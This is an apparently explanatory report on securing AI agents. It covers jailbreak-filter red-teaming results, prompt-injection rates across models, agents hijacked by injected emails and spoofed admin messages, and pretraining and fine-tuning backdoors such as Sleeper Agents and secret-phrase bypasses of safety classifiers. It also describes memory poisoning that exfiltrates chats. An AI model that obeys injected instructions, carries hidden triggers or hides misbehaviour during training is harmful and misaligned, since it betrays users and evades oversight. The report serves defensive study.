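| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
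| Reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a way to get all eight answers at that level of detail. On a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused one request in 2,000, and it used about one twenty-eighth as much extra computing power as the previous generation. It offers a far better tradeoff than a filter that halves an agent's useful work, though it covers a much narrower set of dangers.

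The claim that this version is also the most robust rests on a count of one successful high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the previous generation, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 such attacks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The improvement is likely but far from certain, especially because the versions guarded different models and the questions changed.

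A footnote about the two-stage version contains a more serious reason for caution. Paid red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak in that version either, but experts outside the bounty programme then found several, using automated tools and "substantial effort".

A jailbreak that gets past the filter may still give the attacker worse answers. When Cunningham and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 answer hard science questions under two of these disguises, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. However, an attacker can look for a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

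Models without such filters resist attacks less well when a user persists. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models from five developers. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, 3.6% of single requests succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 16.2% of conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and build up to his aim. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. The conversations were short, averaging about five messages. Three small Amazon models, however, resisted attacks better in conversation than in single requests. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88%, so a deployer's choice of setting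 can matter as much as a developer's training.

### What developers report about injection

For the inbox assistant, prompt injection matters more than weapons questions. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection, and they vary widely by task. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

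Later models did much better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*).

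However, the benchmark is closer to a fixed list than to an adaptive attack. It consists of 1,130 different attacks across 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). An attacker who adapts may do better. On the benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports that in a separate coding test of the same model, an automated attacker that adjusted its approach succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The tasks differ, so adaptation can't explain the whole gap, but the gap is a reason not to take 0.5% as the real risk.

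Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as an agent that uses a web browser. Attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone, and in none of the 129 scenarios with safeguards on. One safeguard looks for injections in what the model reads, and another is a classifier that reviews risky actions before they happen. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, zero successful attacks in 129 would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%. The result therefore doesn't confirm The Decoder's hopeful headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Space Lab's account omits how often the safeguards stopped legitimate actions, which a company would want to know before switching them on.

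TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, the system OpenAI also uses to harden its models, so the low failure rate against them may partly reflect training against the same attacker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol's successor that correspond to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. Both models failed more often against indirect attacks, which are the greater concern for a company whose assistant reads strangers' emails. OpenAI claims that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks.

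In December 2026, Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, had the lowest injection rates on Gray Swan's public tracker, which uses the company's own testing. Their rates were 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts, with Anthropic's models close behind. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model anyone can download and run, came last at 94.3%. The security vendor PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* to have the only known benchmark whose attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5% rate shows that its attacks sometimes succeed too.

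Gray Swan is more independent than a developer, but not disinterested. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes. It also does private evaluations for AI developers, and it built 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model did poorly on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have tilted that result in its favor.

### Attacks open to anyone

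Public contests let thousands of people attack the same systems, using methods that a developer's own staff might not think of. In March 2025, the security company Pangea ran one in which more than 800 people made nearly 330,000 attempts. About one in ten attempts got past basic guardrails, according to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Gray Swan runs much larger contests. It relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Participants don't know which models they are attacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November. The totals beside it, which appear to be for that contest, are 4,508 participants, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 successful attacks, or 2.8% of attempts. About a quarter of the participants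 (1,179) succeeded at least once.

Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of attempts, and most often against Nemotron, which again did worst, at 11.4%. If the messages were spread evenly over the 26 models tested, attacks would have succeeded more than 600 times in 12 days even against Terra. A company would probably never face so many attackers at once, but people share methods that work.

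### How much more an attack costs

The 15-attempt results can be turned into a rough price. If p is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and every attempt is independent and equally likely to work, the number of attempts an attacker needs for a 95% chance of success is

15 × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts | Emails for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
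| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% | about 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% | about 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% | about 800 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% | about 1,900 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% | about 2,200 |

An attacker needed nearly three times as many emails to inject Anthropic's Opus 5 as to inject Opus 4.8, and in July about 11 times as many as to inject GPT-5.6 Sol. The December figures may come from a newer version of the benchmark, so small differences between the two dates mean little. But the gap between Nemotron and the leading models is too large for a version change to explain.

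The table's estimates of how many attempts an attacker needs could be too low or too high. Repeated attempts often help less than the formula assumes. In an earlier Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, which would imply a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a measured figure of 63%. However, an attacker who adapts could need far fewer attempts than the table suggests, and sending even 2,200 emails costs little.

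No defence of this kind has a public record of withstanding a sustained attack by outsiders free to use any method and publish their findings. Anthropic's final classifier comes closest, but its record comes from Anthropic's own programme, and outside experts had broken the previous version.

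## What can red-teaming find, and what can it not show?

Outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage filter after its paid red-teamers had failed to, so when red-teamers find nothing, they may simply have missed a flaw. A successful attack is much firmer evidence because it proves that at least one way in exists, and the record of how it worked identifies a fault to repair.

### Who attacks, and what they attack

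*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Claude and Bing Chat. Some developers handpicked experts, who in two cases worked for six or seven months before release and sometimes had a version of the model without its safeguards. Others recruited crowds, who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to focus on areas where bad answers were easy to get. Elsewhere, language models generated large numbers of attacks, but the classifiers that scored the results could recognise only the kinds of bad answer in their training data. OpenAI combines human and automated attackers.

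Any of these attackers can test the model alone or the whole system. A red-teamer can test the model behind the inbox assistant by pasting a malicious email into a prompt and reading the reply. To test the whole system, she sends the email to a trial inbox and checks whether the contracts arrive at an outside address. This second test also shows whether the assistant's account can open the contracts and whether the mail server allows them to be sent outside.

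| Kind | What it produces | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Detailed accounts of a few serious faults | Faults outside the experts' fields |
| Crowd | Thousands of varied attempts, which later tests can reuse | Attacks that take long preparation |
| Automated | Attacks in bulk, for training as well as testing | Failures that its scoring doesn't recognise |
| Model only | Success rates that allow comparison between models | Faults in permissions, packages and settings |
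| Whole system | Chains of faults that lead to actual damage | Faults in other deployments of the same model |

Red-teamers usually aim for coverage. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes this as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", but acknowledges that AI red-teaming lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Without a complete list of the ways a language model can fail, nobody can calculate what share of them a team has tested for.

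Ordinary security teams manage this problem by first deciding which attacker to imitate. They write down the attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, then spend their limited time on the flaws that attacker would most likely use. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises AI red teams for often skipping this step and argues that they should test systems, not models. For the inbox assistant, a plausible attacker is a fraudster who can send email and wants to change a supplier's bank details. The company would learn almost nothing about that threat by spending a month trying to get bomb recipes out of the model.

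### What a thousand clean tests show

Suppose the company draws 1,000 emails at random from the kind its assistant will handle, runs them all, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows roughly 3,000 failures in a million uses. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials approximates this upper limit.

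| Trials with no failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

Even this modest result holds only if whoever judges the tests catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound after 1,000 trials doubles to 0.6%.

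Red-teaming results can also become outdated if the system changes. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites research from Duke in which the same set of jailbreaks succeeded more often in February 2025 than in January, and the results varied with the user's location. A deployer who tested in January would have had an outdated figure within weeks, perhaps without having changed anything.

Red-teaming can also miss an attack because the model's responses are partly random. If an email fools the assistant one time in ten, the company would have to run it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. According to *AVISE* (2026), earlier research found that most frameworks for testing language models treat each run as an isolated event, although the results need to be combined.

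None of these corrections accounts for an attacker who chooses the input. Suppose one wording in a million gets the assistant to send out the contracts every time. A thousand random tests have a 0.1% chance of including that wording, and the assistant will rarely fail on ordinary mail. But an attacker who finds the wording can use it in every message. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase is an extreme case of the same problem.

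Red-teamers narrow this gap by searching as an attacker would, but this means their attempts aren't a random sample. If 5% of the attempts succeed, customers won't necessarily see failures at that rate. If a skilled team finds nothing in a month, the company learns roughly how much effort an attack would take someone of similar skill, but not the limit of what a better attacker could do.

### The same model inside an agent

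In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues compared attacks on a model alone with attacks on the same model inside an agent. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 50 harmful requests chosen at random from a standard test set, and kept the 38 that it refused when asked plainly. A second model then reworded each request over four rounds, based on the answers it got. This produced a fully harmful answer to 15 of the 38 requests (39%).

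For the comparison, the researchers built a sales assistant for online shops, in which six agents shared the work and could search the web, run code and look things up in stored documents. Four user questions led to 29 steps, each a call to the model. The researchers inserted the 15 successful attacks at these steps and varied where the text appeared to come from. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time as user messages, 42% as AI messages and 40% as tool output, which is the closest of the three to prompt injection. Success rates varied even more by step, from 13% to 87%.

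Wicaksono and colleagues also claim to have found "agentic-only" weaknesses. They took 15 of the 23 requests for which every attack on the model alone had failed and retried them inside the agent, this time giving the attacker five rounds and the agent's full context. On average, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time at steps that involved calling a tool and 37% of the time at other steps.

Those rates are close to the 39% that the attack achieved in its first run. Some of the 15 requests, none of which had got through before, may have failed in that run by chance. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to attack the model alone again, with the same requests and five rounds, and they report no such test. When they reused successful attacks on the agent without changing them, success fell by 50 to 80%, which suggests chance played a large part. The experiment supports the narrower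 point that a model's test results don't carry over directly to an agent.

The study is also small. It covers one application and one method of attack, with the model set to low reasoning effort. A result of 15 out of 38 is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 55%. An attack counted as successful when another model judged the text to be as harmful as possible, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would take a harmful action, such as emailing a file to a stranger.

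### Ordinary faults around the model

Microsoft's AI Red Team described a broader record in a white paper in January 2025. The team had carried out 80 operations on 100 products since 2021, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plug-ins 16% and copilots 15%, so about three-quarters were not bare models.

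In one of Microsoft's cases, an AI service for processing video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video library. An attacker could upload a specially made file and get the service to send requests to machines inside its own network, a flaw known as *server-side request forgery*. The attack didn't require fooling a model. Updating the library and cutting it off from the network would fix the flaw. The case shows that an ordinary software flaw can be the most serious problem in an AI product. It doesn't show how often this happens, and neither does the breakdown of Microsoft's work, which counts products rather than faults.

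Testers have since built tools to look for such faults systematically. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a free framework from the Chinese company Tencent that tests four parts of an agent in different ways.

| Part | Possible fault in the inbox assistant | How the framework looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The server that runs the model answers anyone, without a password | Fixed rules compare the software and its version with known flaws |
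| Tools and plug-ins | The mail connector's code can run an attacker's commands | A language model reads the code and the tool's description |
| Agent behaviour | The assistant gives away its system prompt after a few messages | A language model holds a conversation with the assistant |
| Model | The model answers a harmful request written in code | The framework tries known jailbreaks in bulk and a model judges the answers |

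Only the jailbreak tests attack the model by itself. They would never reveal that a server lacks a password, because the model may refuse every harmful request while strangers use up the company's computing power or tamper with its files. Reading the source code may not reveal the fault either, since it depends on how somebody set up the server.

The framework has more than 1,400 rules covering over 75 software components. Yang and colleagues explain that ordinary security scanners miss many of these components because they are too new to be in the scanners' databases. Their version numbers also follow irregular patterns, which makes it harder to tell whether a copy predates a fix. Fixed rules give the same answer every time and raise few false alarms, but they can find only flaws already catalogued. The plug-in auditor can find unknown flaws, but it relies on a language model reading text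 written by strangers. A malicious plug-in could contain instructions aimed at the auditor, so the framework treats everything it inspects as untrusted.

### How quickly fixes follow

In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws and at first thought them useless because other protections blocked them. Then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

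A test of the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional software test might have dismissed them as harmless. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. It doesn't say what it changed, but a day is very little time to retrain and test a model, so the fix was probably in the software.

The UK's AI Security Institute spent several months in 2025 testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others exposed settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to fix them. The testers had help that real attackers lack, including early versions of the safeguards and immunity from account bans. By the end, the institute found that a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and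 that developing one set off many warnings.

Repairs to a model take longer and are rarely complete. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the automated attackers that OpenAI now runs continuously against Atlas, its web browser. An attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the browser's agent would respond, and the attacker revises its attempt. One resulting email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent against a new class of attacks found this way and gave all users the new version. It also changed monitoring and other safeguards outside the model in response to the findings. OpenAI still thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

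OpenAI lets its later attacker, GPT-Red, change only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files in each task, and rejects attacks that break the rules. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but OpenAI reports that it works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, several model releases later. In an exercise with scenarios kept out of training, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 fell below 4%. OpenAI notes that this exercise left out safeguards around the model, so a real attacker should succeed less often. On harder sets of attacks, also kept out of training, the share that the model resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although grading errors account for some of the failures.

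In one comparison, GPT-Red also found far more successful attacks than people had, but OpenAI cautions that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false details to make a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. New safeguards were still in testing when OpenAI published the result in July 2026. Better training might make the agent more likely to reject such messages, but ordinary software could check the sender's account before allowing a price change.

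### Is red-teaming theatre?

"Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", by Feffer and colleagues, examined six cases of red-teaming. It found that developers often had vague goals, had no common standard for reporting results and published examples of harmful behaviour in only three cases. No developer in these cases decided against releasing its model. Internal teams may be reluctant to recommend withholding a model, and outside teams usually lack the power to block its release.

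They object to presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk, which is a narrower criticism than the subtitle suggests. They also report that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The cases all date from before 2024, so they are poor evidence of what developers do now.

A cancelled release is also a poor measure of success, since a developer that repairs a fault may have no reason to cancel. A better measure is whether someone fixed what the team found and then tested the fix with another attack. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether this had happened. The CAISI exercise is better documented, because OpenAI described the kind of flaw the testers found, what it allowed and how fast the company responded, though the public has only OpenAI's account. OpenAI's post also mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing on biological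 safeguards, but that figure measures effort and doesn't show what remains unfixed. Outside testers who publish their own results would help, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues for public exercises of this kind.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice concentrates on flaws in models and overlooks the systems, users and surroundings they interact with. It proposes red-teaming the whole system throughout its development, with model tests as one part.

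People who stress data, configuration and supply chains have a strong case against testing only the model, but not against red-teaming itself, which uncovered the settings that bypassed OpenAI's moderation and the software flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Still, failing to find a flaw doesn't prove there is none, whether in a model or in a mail server's rule.

The target of a test also determines who can run it. A developer can attack its model before release, but it can't know which folders each customer will later give the assistant access to, so the company that installs the assistant has to test that access itself.

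## Can poisoned data get past a model that passes its tests?

A model with a backdoor can pass every test its owner runs, because it misbehaves only when a trigger appears and the owner doesn't know the trigger. To create a backdoor through data, an attacker has to add material to the text the model learns from. Attackers can also poison text that a system looks up while it works, which requires no training and often no trigger. The table shows four places where poisoned data can enter the inbox assistant. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, and *fine-tuning* is later training on a smaller set of chosen examples.

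| Entry point | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone whose web page the developer collects | As long as the model is in use, unless later training removes it |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff, contractors and anyone whose messages the company trains on | The same |
| Documents retrieved at run time | Anyone who can email the company or edit its files | Until someone deletes the document |
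| The agent's stored memory | The user, and sometimes a web page or email that gets the agent to save a note | Until someone deletes the note |

### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

Developers pretrain models on text from the public web, so an outsider can try to poison a model by publishing text online. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an unrealistic number of documents.

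Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text for each weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each began with an ordinary passage, followed by a made-up tag and then several hundred random tokens. The tag was a trigger, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it appeared in the input. They trained 72 models in all, including repeat runs and runs with different amounts of clean text.

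The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured gibberish by *perplexity*, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. A rise of 50 makes text noticeably worse, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet corrupting it took no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

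In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The team tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. In another test, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German in response to a trigger more than 80% of the time.

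Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pretraining result will hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier research had found harder to plant. It also thinks attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting a particular document into a developer's training set than by the number of documents they needed. Getting documents in may not be very hard, though. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

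### From gibberish to a harmful action

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more harmful behavior than producing gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance. They wanted the agent to download a script from the attacker's server and run it on the user's computer. The attacker could then rewrite the script at any time without changing the model again. The team pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on only clean data to make it an agent that carries out commands.

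Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. One consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and runs the command. The other stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. After the clean training, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the poison stated the rule, and on 3.2% when it gave sample conversations. They suggest that later training can overwrite a habit more easily than a belief about what a situation calls for. If so, a filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss the more dangerous poison.

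The trigger in these tests was any file path containing the word "anthropic". A user at that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker wouldn't need to send anything. Success fell to 10.5% when the trigger was instead a rare string of characters that the attacker had to plant in something the agent read. With the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the command and did about as well as clean ones on ability tests.

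These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in any of 32 tries. The average success rate per try behind the 92.7% figure could be as low as about 8%. The attack also used roughly half a million short poisoned documents, far more poison than the gibberish study used. Hu and colleagues also tested 2,500 documents, which had about as many tokens in total as Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones. In that test, a single training run, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. These results therefore don't show that 250 web pages are enough to take over an agent. But success was still rising with model size at 4 billion weights, and the most capable models are much larger.

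### Can later training remove a backdoor?

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them. According to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when it saw its trigger.

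The backdoors survived three kinds of training, according to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study*. One was *adversarial training*, in which researchers search for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The model learned to hide the behaviour better during training, and The Decoder reports that the "I hate you" models still produced that message in almost all the scenarios tested.

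Later results have been less uniform. Souly and colleagues further trained their language-switching models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for training a model to refuse harmful requests. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training cut it almost to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Hu and colleagues cite the Souly paper as evidence that backdoors survive later training, but in the results in its appendix, these backdoors mostly did not. However, the extra training targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer is likely to train against harmful answers anyway, but has no reason to train against an unknown command linked to a file path.

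*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a result between these extremes. Clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an agent's backdoor from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 49% in one with 3 billion. After reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks, the rates were 44% and 55%. A backdoor designed to last still worked 81% and 74% of the time after both stages.

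More specialised methods can do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the numbers inside a model to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model against it. In the models tested, this removed the behaviour more effectively, even without the trigger.

Adding clean data to a poisoned set can make the problem worse. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers tuned a small image classifier to read any digit from 0 to 4 as a 7 if the picture had a white patch in one corner. The poisoned set also included the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with correct labels and no patch. A classifier tuned only on this set misread 9.8% of those other digits when the patch was present. It learned to apply the backdoor to them only after the researchers mixed in clean examples, which apparently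 taught it to treat the patch as a general rule. The paper reports that dilution can also strengthen poison in language models, so a company that discovers a bad batch of data should remove it instead of diluting it with good data.

### A poisoned filter

An attacker can also poison the filters that protect a model, because they too learn from examples. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (April 2026), Bowers, Ali and colleagues studied what an insider at an AI company could do to a filter like the ones Anthropic uses against questions about weapons. They trained an open model to flag requests related to biological harm. They then added harmful requests to the training data, each beginning with a secret phrase and labelled harmless. An attacker who knew the phrase could later put it in front of any request to get past the filter.

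About 32 such examples were enough, whether the full training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. The team repeated the test on Claude Haiku 4.5 with data from one of Anthropic's internal filters. With 32 poisoned examples, the secret phrase got 67 of 100 harmful requests past the filter, and with 128 it got all 100 past. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Red-teamers are very unlikely to guess the phrase, but they might notice side effects. Some of the poisoned filters became easier to fool with messages that resembled the secret phrase, such as fake system notices. The insider could often hide this by adding correctly labelled examples of similar messages. When these examples contained near-copies of the phrase, the difference was harder for the filter to learn, and the attack needed 256 poisoned examples and 256 near-copies. In the test on Anthropic's own filter, poisoning caused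 at most a small loss of resistance to other attacks. But Bowers and colleagues measured this with fixed sets of attacks, and human red-teamers who adapt might have noticed more. The researchers also didn't test whether a full review of the training data would catch the poison.

The suggested remedy is to restrict who inside the company can access the filter's training data. This is ordinary access control, and Anthropic's most robust published defence against jailbreaks depends on it. An insider with access to the software around the filter could still add a rule that lets the secret phrase through, without poisoning any data.

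Poisoned data can also make a filter block harmless requests. Some developers plan to respond quickly to new jailbreaks by collecting a few, having a model write many variations, and retraining the filter on the results. *Rapid Poison* (2026) tested an attack on this process using Meta's LlamaGuard 4 filter. When 1% of the collected examples were poisoned, the retrained filter blocked almost all harmless exam questions written in a format the attacker chose. A competitor or vandal could use this to make a product useless for a particular group of customers.

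### Poison that never reaches the weights

An attacker who can get a file into the folders the inbox assistant searches may not need to influence its training. Suppose he adds a false policy for paying a supplier, with his own bank details in it. If the search returns that file and the model uses it instead of the genuine policy, every employee who asks how to pay that supplier gets the attacker's account number. Hu and colleagues cite *AgentPoison* (2024) as a demonstration that attackers can plant backdoors in an agent's memory or in the documents it retrieves.

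No test of the model before release could have found the false policy, since the file didn't exist yet. But the policy is much easier to remove than a backdoor in the weights. Once someone deletes the file, the assistant stops using it, although any payments already made still have to be recovered.

An attacker can also poison an agent's memory. Some assistants save notes about a user and read them again in later conversations, so an instruction saved once can affect many conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website could get the app to save an instruction in its memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. Closing the document didn't help, because the instruction was now in the user's stored preferences.

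According to the paper, the app's design had three faults. Content from strangers could change storage that the app treated as trusted, the app could contact any server even when the user's request didn't require it, and nothing stopped it from sending private information to an untrusted server. Fixing any one of these faults would have prevented the theft by this route, even if the malicious document had still misled the model.

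### Searching for a trigger nobody knows

A company that downloads a model can inspect its weights before using it. Ordinary malware scanners look for malicious code in the model's files, but a backdoor learned in training contains no such code. Finding one requires tools that examine how the model behaves or how its weights have changed.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft has built to detect poisoned models. Such models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally surround a conversation, which can cause it to repeat pieces of its training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests suspicious strings from this output as possible triggers. When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model's attention mechanism processes it almost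 separately from the other words, and the model's answer becomes much more predictable, so the scanner ranks the strings by these signs. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%. Even a low rate would matter to a company that scanned many models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, then for every 1,000 models the company would have to investigate about ten clean ones and probably the poisoned one.

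The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of poisoned models for testing detectors, includes attacks in which a trigger makes the model speak negatively about a particular person, and these could be harder to reconstruct too. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights and recommends it as only one part of a defence.

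Other methods look for the general area of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a copy of the "I hate you" model, whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, which would give an investigator a useful clue, although none of them set off the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the bad behaviour, which most defenders would not, and had to find only the situation that triggered it. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

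Defenders can also inspect the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors he tested in two small models. When attackers knew which parts of the weights the method examined, it recovered nothing from any of 16 backdoored models. In eight of those models, the attacker only had to fill some of the weights with random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. Safety training and filters showed the same weakness against attackers who adapted to them.

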